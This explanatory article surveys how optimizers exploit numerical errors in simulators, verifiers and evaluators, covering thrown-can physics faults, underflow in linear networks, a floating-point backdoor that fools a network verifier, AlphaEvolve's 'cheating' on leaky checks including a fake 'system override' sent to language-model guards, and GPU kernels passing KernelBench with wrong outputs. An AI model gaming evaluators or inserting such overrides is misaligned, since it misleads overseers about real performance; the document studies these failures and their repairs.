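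Researchers can also give up before the repairs are finished. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted an evolutionary algorithm to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The first results put every atom at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model did not rule out. They corrected the model and ran the search again, but the new results broke a different physical law. Lehman and colleagues report that the physicists then ended the collaboration.

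An optimizer tends to find simulator faults that raise its score, and people notice those faults when a score looks too good or a behavior looks strange. A fault that lowers scores can be mistaken for a weak robot. Zhou and colleagues had to build a separate tool to find the thrown cans. The tool records every step and flags any object that starts moving faster than gravity or contact with the robot can explain. People still had to check its output, because on two of the benchmarks fewer than a third of the flags were real faults.

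These errors do more harm if nobody notices them before the controller reaches a real robot. A real limb gains no energy from twitching, and a real floor does not let a robot sink in and then throw it out. Less dramatic errors matter too. Another survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), gives the example of a grasp that works in simulation but slips on the real robot. Transfer from simulation can still succeed. Cheney and colleagues show a series of photographs of a soft robot that earlier researchers had designed by evolution and then built. The robot moved in a pressure chamber that made its material swell and shrink.

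### What randomizing the simulator can fix

To improve transfer, researchers often use domain randomization, which varies quantities such as mass and friction during training. A controller that works only at one exact mass then scores badly. Randomization should also discourage exploits that depend on exact values, such as a collision error that occurs only at one angle, if it changes that angle.

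Randomizing physical parameters such as mass and stiffness is much less useful against errors that occur across the whole range of values. With Euler's method, a simulated spring's energy is multiplied at each step by 1 + h²k/m, where h is the time step, k is the stiffness and m is the mass. This factor is greater than 1 for every mass and stiffness, so randomizing them changes how fast the energy grows but doesn't stop the growth. Varying the time step has the same limitation. Semi-implicit Euler removes the steady growth without randomization, as long as the time step is not too long.

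Zhou and colleagues' experiments show something similar for the thrown cans, although they were not testing domain randomization. They placed a can in the basket in 300 positions, without a robot, and counted how often the simulator threw it.

| Simulator and change | Cans thrown |
|---|---|
| PhysX with the benchmark's settings | 91% |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% |
| PhysX, more rounds of calculation per step | 90% |
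| PhysX, objects pushed apart at no more than 1 metre per second | 65% |
| PhysX, objects pushed apart at no more than 0.1 metres per second | 0% |
| MuJoCo with its default settings | 5% |
| MuJoCo, overlaps removed more quickly | 42% |

Changing the mass made almost no difference. Limiting the speed at which PhysX pushed objects apart helped, but could also interfere with legitimate contact. Keeping the 1-metre-per-second limit on throughout a different basket task reduced one controller's success rate from 90% to 50%. Correcting the faulty threshold was the better repair, since it left that controller's overall success rate on 39 other tasks essentially unchanged.

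MuJoCo threw fewer cans because it removes an overlap gradually, over several steps. Testing a controller in two engines can therefore expose behavior that depends on one engine's errors, although the second engine has errors too. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) tested a four-legged robot with an arm in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. The robot's body swung from side to side in Isaac Gym, while its feet slid in MuJoCo. Adjusting MuJoCo's friction reduced the sliding but gave the feet an unrealistic amount of grip.

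When two simulators give different results, a test on a real robot can show which is closer to reality. The second *Physical AI* survey recommends judging a simulator by matched tests of this kind rather than by its speed or visual realism. Zhou and colleagues compared five controllers this way. The original version of PhysX ranked the wrong controller first, while the corrected version ranked all five in the same order as the real-robot tests. On a different benchmark with eight controllers, correcting the scores for thrown objects did not change the ranking.

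## Rounding errors that neural networks compute with or fail on

In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, underflow (the loss of results too close to zero to represent) made a neural network better at its task, even though the mathematics of its design ruled that out. In the earlier cases, by contrast, a numeric artifact usually made a score misleading.

### Why extra linear layers should add nothing

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and then usually applies a nonlinear function. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

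Without the nonlinear function, a network gains no expressive power from its depth, as *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013) points out. If one layer computes 2x + 1 and the next multiplies that by 3 and adds 4, the result is 6x + 7, which a single layer could have computed.

This rules out some very simple tasks, such as computing the "exclusive or" function, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. A linear function has the form f(x, y) = ax + by + c, so f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) always equals f(1, 0) + f(0, 1), because both sums are a + b + 2c. For exclusive or, the first sum is 0 and the second is 2, so no linear network can compute it in exact arithmetic.

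### How underflow breaks the rule

The smallest positive number that the 32-bit format holds at full precision is 2^−126, or about 10^−38. The format also has smaller, less precise numbers called subnormals, but some software replaces them with zero. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) explains that TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, did this in all its own operations except matrix multiplication. This made the gap between zero and 2^−126 about eight million times as wide as the gap between 2^−126 and the next number up.

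At this scale, even addition can give wrong totals that depend on the order of the numbers. If 2^−126 counts as one unit, adding 2.5, −1.6 and 1 units should give 1.9. Adding them in that order gives 1, because 2.5 − 1.6 is 0.9, which becomes zero. Adding −1.6 and 1 first gives a total of 2.5, because their sum, −0.6, also becomes zero.

A network with no nonlinear function can use this to compute exclusive or. In one example, the first layer computes x + y and (x + y)/2, then divides both by 2^126. The second layer subtracts twice the second number from the first and multiplies the result by 2^126. In exact arithmetic the two parts cancel, so the output is always 0. The table gives the intermediate values in units of 2^−126.

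| Inputs | x + y | Half of x + y | Half of x + y as stored | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When exactly one input is 1, the half unit disappears and there is nothing to cancel the first number.

### Learning to read digits with underflow

OpenAI tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, using a network with three linear layers and about 670,000 weights. The program divided the first layer's results by 2^125 so that any result between −0.5 and 0.5 became zero. It then multiplied the final results by 2^125 to return them to an ordinary size.

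The usual training method, backpropagation, could not exploit this. It calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, using a formula for the slope of each operation. Those formulas assume exact arithmetic, so the slopes describe a linear network rather than the running program. In the exclusive-or example, by these formulas, changing x has no effect on the output.

*MNIST the Hard Way* (Saunders, 2018) describes evolution strategies, which don't use these formulas. The program makes many copies of the network, adds small random changes to each copy's weights and scores every copy. It then averages the changes, weighting each by its copy's score, and moves the network in that direction. The scores come from running the actual program, so they include the effects of underflow.

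| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies, with values small enough to underflow | Over 99% | 96.7% |

The network's error rate on images outside its training set fell from 8% to 3.3%. OpenAI attributes the gain in training accuracy to the nonlinear behavior of very small numbers. The researchers had chosen the scale that put the network's values in the range where this behavior occurs, so the optimizer did not discover it by itself. But it did find hundreds of thousands of weights that used the effect well, without having a formula for it.

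A network like this depends on how its software handles subnormals. If a computer keeps them, the exclusive-or network stores the half unit correctly and outputs 0 for every input.

Tom Murphy, also known as Tom 7, did something similar with ordinary rounding in *GradIEEEnt half decent* (2023). The paper appeared in *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2023*, a collection of mostly joke research from the Association for Computational Heresy. Murphy recalls raising the idea about 20 years earlier, when a professor explained that a network needs a nonlinear function. He concedes that the professor was right for practical purposes, and the paper explores impractical ones.

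Murphy built functions using only addition and multiplication by constants, and chose the 16-bit format because its rounding errors are large. From 1,024 to 2,048, this format can store only whole numbers, so adding 1,024 to a small positive number and then subtracting 1,024 rounds it to a whole number. An input of 0.4 gives 0 and an input of 0.8 gives 1, whereas in exact arithmetic doubling the input would double the output. Murphy shows that functions built this way can replace the usual nonlinear function in a neural network. Compilers, which translate source code into a runnable program, have some speed settings that simplify arithmetic as if it were exact. This can remove the rounding errors, so Murphy's programs need those settings turned off.

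### When a proof describes a different program

OpenAI's network used rounding to do its task, and the accuracy score measured the program that actually ran. Rounding causes a different problem when someone proves that a network is safe, because the proof may be based on exact arithmetic while the computer rounds. Such a proof would show, for example, that the exclusive-or network always outputs 0.

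Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a network classify it differently. Programs called verifiers try to prove that a network is robust to such changes, meaning that it gives every image within a chosen distance of the original the same classification. A complete verifier is supposed to settle every case, while an incomplete one is faster but sometimes can't decide.

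Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested the complete verifier MIPVerify. It turns the question of whether a network is robust into an optimization problem and passes it to a commercial solver that uses floating-point arithmetic. They darkened a photograph or an image of a digit until the verifier could only just prove the network robust on it. Then they found the nearby image that came closest to changing the classification and made tiny random changes to its pixels until the network misclassified it.

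The test covered 64 images and five ways of running the same network in PyTorch, another machine-learning library. The five versions are mathematically equivalent but do their arithmetic differently, so they round differently. Of the 320 combinations, 82 produced an image that the verifier had ruled out. One version, which uses a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors, failed on 32 of the 64 images. The other four together failed on 50 of 256 combinations.

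These images were extreme cases because the search looked for places where the proof had almost no room to spare. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, could not prove robustness for any of the darkened digits, so it did not wrongly certify any of them. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, they fooled CROWN too, under all five ways of running it.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that a designer who controls the network can do much more damage. They built a network in which two enormous numbers cancel and leave a 1. In double precision, 10^17 − 10^17 + 1 gives 1, but 10^17 + 1 − 10^17 gives 0, because adding 1 to 10^17 doesn't change the stored value. The network added its numbers in an order that kept the 1, but the verifier MIPVerify lost the 1 with all three solvers they tried.

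They used this as a hidden switch in a network that reads digits. If the top-left pixel was brighter than 5% of the maximum, the network changed its answer to the next digit, so a 3 became a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so the switch didn't affect ordinary test accuracy. MIPVerify calculated that small changes could cause errors on 4.38% of the test images, the same as for the original network, when the correct figure was 100%.

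Zombori and colleagues also propose a defense that randomly changes every weight by up to about one part in a billion. Ordinary accuracy stays the same, but the enormous numbers no longer cancel. About half the time, this turns the switch off permanently. Otherwise the switch still works, but the verifier can usually detect it, and in one test did so for 98.3% of the images. They warn that other numerical attacks are probably possible, and that a reliable verifier must account for details such as the order of additions.

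### How verifier builders have responded

According to Zombori and colleagues, the Reluplex verifier's designers explicitly considered rounding but still proposed floating-point arithmetic because it was more efficient.

Jia and Rinard argue against relying on a safety margin, such as proving robustness at a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the error is smaller than the margin, especially if an attacker designed the network. They suggest rounding the network's calculations to multiples of a fixed step, coarse enough to remove any difference between the verifier's arithmetic and the network's, but researchers at the time knew much less about training and verifying such networks.

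Other verifiers calculate a range that must contain each value, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. ERAN, a set of verification tools, includes such methods, some of which predate both attacks. But Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that many well-known verifiers, including Marabou and α,β-CROWN, still assume exact arithmetic.

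Murray examined a verifier that does its own calculations in exact fractions and comes with a formal proof of correctness. The verifier takes the margin, which is the winning class's lead over each other class, and calculates a limit L on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. It certifies the image if the margin is larger than L times the chosen distance. For example, if the margin is 5, L is 10 and the distance is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 3, so the classification is safe.

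L is usually an overestimate, but not always by enough to cover the network's rounding errors. Murray found false certificates for three networks, though only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. People normally use distances between 0.141 and 0.3 for these networks, and a search among ordinary test images found no false certificates at those distances.

The result changed when Murray altered the networks. Adding a million to certain internal values of the MNIST network, then subtracting the effect later, changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so these steps introduce large rounding errors. Test accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes to a network for the more complex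 CIFAR-10 images produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

Rounding is a legitimate concern when a network's supplier could gain from a false certificate. There is much less evidence of danger in ordinarily trained networks. In all three studies, researchers set out to break the proofs, and none shows that training alone finds such a fault.

### Sound verification in 2026

Murray's own verifier requires the margin to exceed the sum of L times the distance and an upper bound on the rounding error. In the earlier example, it would certify the image only if that bound were below 2. This is safer but certifies fewer images. For each tool, the table shows the percentage of test images that the networks classified correctly and the tool certified, using 32-bit arithmetic. EMNIST adds handwritten letters to the digits, and Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

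| Test images | Murray, ignoring rounding | Murray, including rounding | ERAN, ignoring rounding | ERAN, including rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| EMNIST (by class) | 75.4% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 52.1% |
| EMNIST (balanced) | 71.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |

The two tools define distance differently, so the useful comparison is between the columns for the same tool. The last column overstates ERAN's performance because Murray used a modified version that undercounts its rounding errors. In double precision, neither tool lost any certificates when it accounted for rounding.

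Researchers can also verify the network's code instead of its mathematical description. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that the usual file formats for exchanging networks leave out details that affect rounding, so researchers write the network as a program, usually in C, and apply general tools for checking software. Murray reports that the networks in that paper's benchmark have at most 170,000 parameters (weights and biases) and that the tools solve few of the problems.

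Murray used Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove the theory behind the new verifier, but the verifier that produced these results is a separate Python program without such a proof. The theory also assumes that each operation rounds in the standard way, which specialized AI hardware may not do. The verifier issued no certificates for the altered networks, which is the safe result, or for networks running in 16-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are largest.

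## Tolerances in the checking of mathematical records

AI systems now search for record-breaking mathematical objects, and a program usually checks whether each one is valid. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, is designed for problems whose answer is an object that can be scored, such as an arrangement of circles that fills a square as well as possible.

AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. In each round it gives some of the best ones to a language model, which rewrites parts of their code. An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, runs the new programs and scores what they produce. Later rounds start from the highest-scoring programs.

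In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) apply AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. When they only wanted a good mathematical object, they had AlphaEvolve evolve search routines instead of programs that write down an answer. Each routine has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, so one slow call to the language model can lead to millions of quick trials. This makes the system good at finding records, but also gives it many chances to find a fault in the evaluator.

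### Infinite conditions and finite tests

A computer cannot directly test many mathematical conditions. It would have to check infinitely many points to confirm that a function is never negative, or compare two distances to infinitely many digits to confirm that two spheres touch. Whoever writes the evaluator has to substitute a finite test, such as checking the function at a few points or accepting a distance that is off by a millionth.

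Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited approximate checks instead of solving the problem. They don't say how many of their 67 problems it affected. Their main example is a "leaky verifier", an evaluator that tests a condition such as positivity only at separate points.

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) passes, because it is zero at 0.1 and 0.2 and positive at the other nine points. But at 0.15 it equals −0.0025. Multiplying the function by 1,000 deepens the dip to −2.5, and it still passes. If a deeper dip raises the score, an optimizer will keep deepening it. A finer grid narrows the gaps between checked points, but the function can still be negative inside them.

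Something similar happened with the first problem the researchers tried, which concerns how much a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator used numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve from a finite number of samples. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the estimate to earn an impossibly high score.

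The paper does not describe those functions in detail, but a narrow spike is one way this can work. Suppose the evaluator samples a curve every 0.1 and treats each sample as the height of a strip 0.1 wide. A spike of height 1 and width 0.001 has an area of 0.001. If it sits on a sample point, the evaluator records an area of 0.1, which is 100 times too large. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions, which are made of flat pieces of fixed width. A program can add up their areas without sampling.

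In another problem, the error came from how the evaluator connected points on a plot. A graph here is a set of dots with lines between some pairs, and the problem asks how few triangles it can contain for a given share of all possible lines. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph as a point, with the share of lines on one axis and the share of triangles on the other, then connected the points with straight segments and measured the area underneath. A smaller area was better.

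The true minimum is a curve made of arcs that bulge upward, so a straight line between two points on the same arc passes below the curve, through combinations that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that these lines cut off as much area as possible, and its score beat the theoretical optimum. The researchers noticed because mathematicians had already solved this problem. They had told AlphaEvolve only to return 100 lists of numbers, not what the problem was, so it had no information showing that the lines were illegitimate.

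The repair used the fact that the minimum share of triangles never falls as the share of lines grows, and never rises with a slope of more than 3. From each point, the new evaluator drew a flat line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area under all of these lines. That area can be larger than the true one but never smaller, so any error now worsens AlphaEvolve's score. With this change, its answers converged to the correct curve.

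The researchers prevented some other exploits in advance. One problem was to find infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by a number that approaches zero as the lines become parallel, which magnifies rounding errors. To keep AlphaEvolve from exploiting this with nearly parallel cylinders, the researchers required all the contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. In a problem about convex polygons with many corners, the evaluator rejected any set of points in which two were too close together or three were almost in line.

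Some of the cheating exploited language models rather than arithmetic. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve's programs had to guess a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model, and they learned to phrase a question so that the model revealed the function. In a logic puzzle with prizes, cheap models played the guards. AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood complicated questions. AlphaEvolve reached the full $110 with a fake "system override" that ordered the guards to tell the truth.

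An evaluator can also compute the wrong formula. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports this error in AlphaEvolve's published code for another problem about functions that overlap with themselves. The code should have removed the sign of each overlap value before taking the largest, but it removed the sign afterwards. For the values 3 and −10, it would return 3 instead of 10. With the correct formula, the function behind AlphaEvolve's reported bound of 1.4557 scores substantially worse. Georgiev and colleagues list the two versions as separate problems, with bounds of 1.4688 for the original and 1.4557 for the other.

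### Packing 26 circles into a square

In one of AlphaEvolve's best-known problems, the size of the tolerance affects the record. The task is to place 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles can differ in size but must not overlap or cross the square's edge. Many circles touch in a tight packing, so a tiny rounding error can turn a contact into an overlap. Some evaluators therefore accept very small overlaps.

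AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.63586276, and two later systems raised it further. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve needed only about 150 programs (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, *ShinkaEvolve*, 2025). ThetaEvolve used a single small open model and could also train it during the search. The figures and tolerances below come from Wang and colleagues, who built ThetaEvolve.

| Packing | Error the evaluator accepts | Sum of radii |
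|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | None | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 10^−7 | 2.635983283 |
| ThetaEvolve, original score | 10^−6 | 2.6359857 |
| ThetaEvolve, after shrinking the circles | None | 2.63598308 |

ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve is about 0.00012. If the square were a metre wide, that would be about an eighth of a millimetre in total across the 26 circles. The tolerance might account for a lead this small.

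Suppose an evaluator accepts errors of up to t. If a packing of 26 circles passes, shrinking every radius by t makes it valid without any tolerance, because the gap between each pair of circles grows by 2t and the gap between each circle and the walls grows by t. This lowers the sum of the radii by 26t, so the tolerance can't have added more than that.

A tolerance of 10^−7 could add at most 0.0000026 to the sum, or about 2% of ShinkaEvolve's lead. A tolerance of 10^−6 could add at most 0.000026, or about 22%. Shrinking ShinkaEvolve's circles by that much would still leave a sum of about 2.63596, which is above AlphaEvolve's, so the improvement is real.

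The gap between the packing records is weaker evidence of which system searches better. Georgiev and colleagues explain that earlier records were given to three decimal places, so they published a simplified packing with truncated values, just good enough to improve the third decimal. Other researchers then refined that packing, and a brief new run of AlphaEvolve beat their refinements. But the later systems did more than restore the missing digits. Wang and colleagues report that their packing is asymmetric, while AlphaEvolve's is symmetric, and that it looks close to ShinkaEvolve's.

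The ranking of ShinkaEvolve and ThetaEvolve depends on the tolerance. Wang and colleagues give ShinkaEvolve's sum as 2.635983283 in one place and 2.63598283 in another, possibly because they dropped a digit. ThetaEvolve's strictly valid sum, 2.63598308, is lower than the first figure and higher than the second. Either way, the difference is less than 0.0000003, while a tolerance of 10^−7 could add nearly ten times as much to a sum. A fair comparison would have to apply the same tolerance, preferably zero, to both packings.

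### From nearly valid to exactly valid

Shrinking works for circle packing because slightly smaller circles are still allowed. An evaluator can also require a safety margin from the start. In a problem about stacking blocks to reach as far as possible over the edge of a table, the evaluator rejected any stack whose centre of mass came within a small tolerance of the edge. AlphaEvolve's program used the usual formula for the best stack and then moved every block back by twice the tolerance, so it lost a tiny amount of overhang instead of gaining any.

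The sizes are fixed in the kissing problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593. The evaluator added up all the overlaps, so a valid arrangement should score exactly zero, but rounding often makes that unattainable. Georgiev and colleagues looked for a total below about 10^−20, which was small enough for them to prove that an exact arrangement exists. Double precision cannot measure an overlap that small, because the centres of spheres of radius 1 must be at least 2 apart, and double-precision numbers just below 2 are spaced about 2 × 10^−16 apart.

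The touching cylinders are harder still, because the condition is an equality. If the cylinders have a radius of 1, the central lines of each pair must be exactly 2 apart. For seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reduced the sum of the squared errors to around 10^−23, so the distances were off by a few trillionths at most. Other mathematicians had already proved that seven cylinders can all touch, and Georgiev and colleagues note that similar techniques could turn AlphaEvolve's solution into a proof. For eight cylinders, the error never fell below 0.003, which suggests but doesn't prove that eight cylinders can't all touch.

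A proof of this kind shows that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. For example, no program can write down every digit of the square root of 2, but 1.4142 squared is less than 2 and 1.4143 squared is more than 2, so the exact root lies between 1.4142 and 1.4143. For harder problems, programs can use interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges rounded outward. Some neural-network verifiers also use this method.

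A near-solution is only a candidate until someone proves that an exact solution exists. AlphaEvolve searched for spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere such that every polynomial up to a chosen degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. Its evaluator accepted errors below 10^−8. Some of the resulting sets improved on the published size bounds, but Georgiev and colleagues call them high-precision candidates and leave the proof to future work, for which they suggest Arb or FLINT, two software libraries for rigorous arithmetic.

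Whole numbers can avoid rounding. One problem is to find how often a given number of points can lie on a given number of lines. Floating-point arithmetic can't reliably distinguish a point on a line from one very close to it. The researchers therefore restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and described the lines with fractions, so the evaluator could check each case exactly. This excludes some arrangements, so the search could miss the best answer, but the evaluator can't count a point that is merely close to a line.

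Exact methods can also lower the score. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, the goal is to find the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors and often failed after thousands of steps. The researchers instead represented the sofa as a cloud of points, moved it in very small steps and counted only the cells that certainly stayed inside the corridor. They estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best sofa at 1.84 but can guarantee only 1.81. The guaranteed volume is still larger than their estimates for the two earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77.

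### Separating the search from the proof

Exact arithmetic is often too slow to use on every candidate. Georgiev and colleagues tried two evaluators on a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, which describe them as combinations of waves. One used floating-point numbers and was fast but could accept wrong answers, while the other used exact fractions and was slower but more reliable. The problem asks how soon a function and its transform can both stop being negative for good, if both are negative at zero. The evaluator must find the last place where the function changes sign, and its answer will be wrong if it misses a small dip below zero farther out.

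*NeuralCert* (Roeling, 2026) addresses the same problem by separating the search from the proof. A neural network or another numerical method proposes a candidate. A second program rebuilds the candidate in an exact form and writes a certificate containing the claimed bound and the data needed to recompute it. A third, much smaller program checks the certificate. The three parts share no code for numerical evaluation, so an error that affects the search is less likely to affect the check.

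This separation exposed two false improvements. The first came from a problem about gaps between prime numbers. The search found a score above 8 that looked trustworthy because it was stable on finer grids and didn't exceed a known upper limit. The result failed when Roeling tried to rebuild the function exactly. The optimizer had settled on a sharply concentrated function, and an inconsistency in the numerical integration had inflated its score. Roeling later certified a score slightly above 8 by a different method.

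The second false improvement came from the Fourier problem. The search kept moving toward equations with condition numbers between 10^17 and 10^18, so high that double precision could not guarantee a single correct digit of the answer. Recalculating with more digits showed that the apparent gains were false.

Roeling then reformulated the Fourier problem so that each candidate was a polynomial multiplied by a function that is always positive. Each candidate's sign therefore depends only on the polynomial, so the program converted the polynomial's coefficients to exact fractions and used a Sturm chain, a method for counting a polynomial's distinct zeros in an interval. Together with exact factorization, this covers the whole range, including the gaps between grid points. This method proved a bound of 0.5725887, compared with a previously published 0.572990.

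The two projects report this quantity differently, but squaring Roeling's bound gives 0.32786, which matches one of AlphaEvolve's figures to five decimal places. The exact proof therefore supports that figure. AlphaEvolve's lowest figure, 0.321591, would be a better bound than Roeling's, but Georgiev and colleagues don't say whether the fast evaluator or the exact one produced it. They also cite an unpublished bound of 0.3102 by other mathematicians.

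A certificate of this kind proves a bound for one object. A formula meant to cover infinitely many cases needs a general proof, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step. In 2025 Georgiev and colleagues used Lean to check such a proof for a construction that contains a line in every direction in a three-dimensional space with finitely many points. Google's AlphaEvolve found the pattern, its Deep Think system wrote a proof, and its AlphaProof system translated the proof into Lean. The proofs for four and five dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked them by hand.

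Lean removes the need for a tolerance, but it checks only the statement someone has written. If someone had copied the misplaced sign from AlphaEvolve's overlap problem into Lean, a correct proof would still have been a proof of the wrong statement.

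## Tolerances and reduced precision in the grading of GPU code

AI companies run their models on graphics processors (GPUs), using short programs called kernels that each carry out one numerical step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, estimates that optimized kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Researchers therefore want to know whether language models can write such kernels.

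The standard test is *KernelBench*, a set of 250 main tasks that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues published in 2025. A model receives working PyTorch code and has to write a faster version that does the same calculation. The evaluator runs both versions on the same random inputs. If the outputs are close enough, the score depends on the speedup, which is 2 if the new version takes 5 milliseconds and the original takes 10.

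A kernel can run faster by calculating with fewer digits, or by skipping work as long as the resulting errors stay within the tolerance. Some models have also tampered with the timer or returned stored answers, but those exploits don't depend on arithmetic.

### Why the evaluator accepts small errors

The usual test requires every number in the output to satisfy

|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|.

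The absolute tolerance is atol and the relative tolerance is rtol. If both are 0.01 and the correct value is 100, the test accepts errors of up to 1.01. If the correct value is 0, it accepts errors of up to 0.01, whereas a purely relative test would accept none.

Requiring exact equality would reject correct kernels, because a GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel and different kernels add them in different orders, which changes the rounding. *Investigating ET-SoC-1 Vector and Parallel Performance with sGEMM* (2026) reports that an absolute tolerance of 0.0001 is too strict for 32-bit matrix multiplication when each result is a sum of 4,096 products. Even the standard libraries OpenBLAS and cuBLAS disagree on one value at that size. The paper uses an absolute tolerance that grows with the number of products and reaches about 0.0009 for 4,096. The chip it tests also replaces subnormal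 numbers with zero, as TensorFlow did in OpenAI's experiment, so results may not match exactly even if the order of addition is the same.

In February 2025, METR described KernelBench's tolerance as an absolute tolerance of 0.01. By 2026, the evaluator had changed to absolute and relative tolerances of 0.0001 each for 32-bit tasks and 0.01 each for 16-bit tasks.

### An output of zeros that passes

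A fixed absolute tolerance fails badly when the correct answers are smaller than the tolerance. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found this problem in KernelBench's softmax task. Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each row in this task has 393,216 numbers, so the average share is about 0.0000025.

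With the 16-bit tolerance, the evaluator accepts an error of 0.01, about 4,000 times the average correct value. A kernel that outputs only zeros passes, because it is wrong by only about 0.0000025 on each number. The relative part of the test adds just 1% of that value to the tolerance, which is negligible.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the first 60 tasks and found four in which zeros would pass.

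| Task | Largest correct value | Zeros pass at 0.0001 (32-bit) | Zeros pass at 0.01 (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | No | Yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | No | Yes |

Two of the kernels that language models wrote for the study benefited from this. One divided each row of 393,216 numbers into blocks of 1,024 and applied softmax to each block separately. Each block added up to 1, so the whole row added up to 384 instead of 1. The numbers were typically hundreds of times too large, but they were still only around 0.001, so the errors were well within the tolerance. The evaluator recorded a speedup of 1.741, and the researchers treated this kernel as their best result for two days.

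The other kernel recorded a speedup of 283 and wrote only 0.3% of its output. Its rows added up to 0.0026, as they would if it wrote correct values for one block of 1,024 numbers and left the rest at zero. The researchers investigated only because the speed was physically impossible. Softmax has to read every input and write every output, and memory isn't fast enough to do that in the recorded time.

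KernelBench also has a program that checks for cheating, but it searches for calls to existing libraries, and neither kernel made any. The researchers did no training, so they never rewarded the models for exploiting the tolerance. The first kernel looks like an ordinary programming mistake. But generating many kernels and keeping the fastest one that passes favors mistakes that save time. Agarwal and colleagues warn that developers may also use the benchmark as a reward in reinforcement learning, which would train models to repeat such mistakes.

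They propose several checks to replace the fixed tolerance:

- The evaluator measures the total error relative to the size of the whole correct output and rejects anything above 2%. An output of zeros has an error of 100%.
- It compares the share of the output that the kernel wrote with the share that should be nonzero.
- It tests known properties of the calculation, such as the rule that every softmax row adds up to 1.

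Any one of these would have caught both kernels. Relative measures also need care, because dividing by a correct value very close to zero can turn a harmless rounding error into an enormous one. An early version of the researchers' check made three correct kernels look wrong by a factor of 10^11. The researchers also repeated the original fault in the first draft of 12 new tasks for recommendation systems, where one task's largest output was 0.0125, barely above the 16-bit tolerance. After they rescaled the data, the largest output in every task was at least 38 times the tolerance.

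### Repairing the tasks

In 2025, METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks. It removed every task whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because rounding errors could decide whether an answer passed. It also removed tasks whose outputs were too uniform or hardly changed when the inputs did. Some of the removed tasks had a constant answer, such as the average of a softmax row, which depends only on the row's length.

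Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains that KernelBench's developers replaced a task only when they could not fix it. They kept some unusual operations that METR had flagged, because real systems use them. They fixed tasks that multiplied their inputs down to almost zero, reordered operations that cancelled each other out, and widened the choice of random inputs. They also enlarged many tasks, because some had finished too quickly to time properly.

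Enlarging a softmax task lengthens its rows, which makes every output smaller while the tolerance stays the same. METR's rule would have excluded all four tasks that Agarwal and colleagues found in 2026, because the largest correct value in each is below 0.01.

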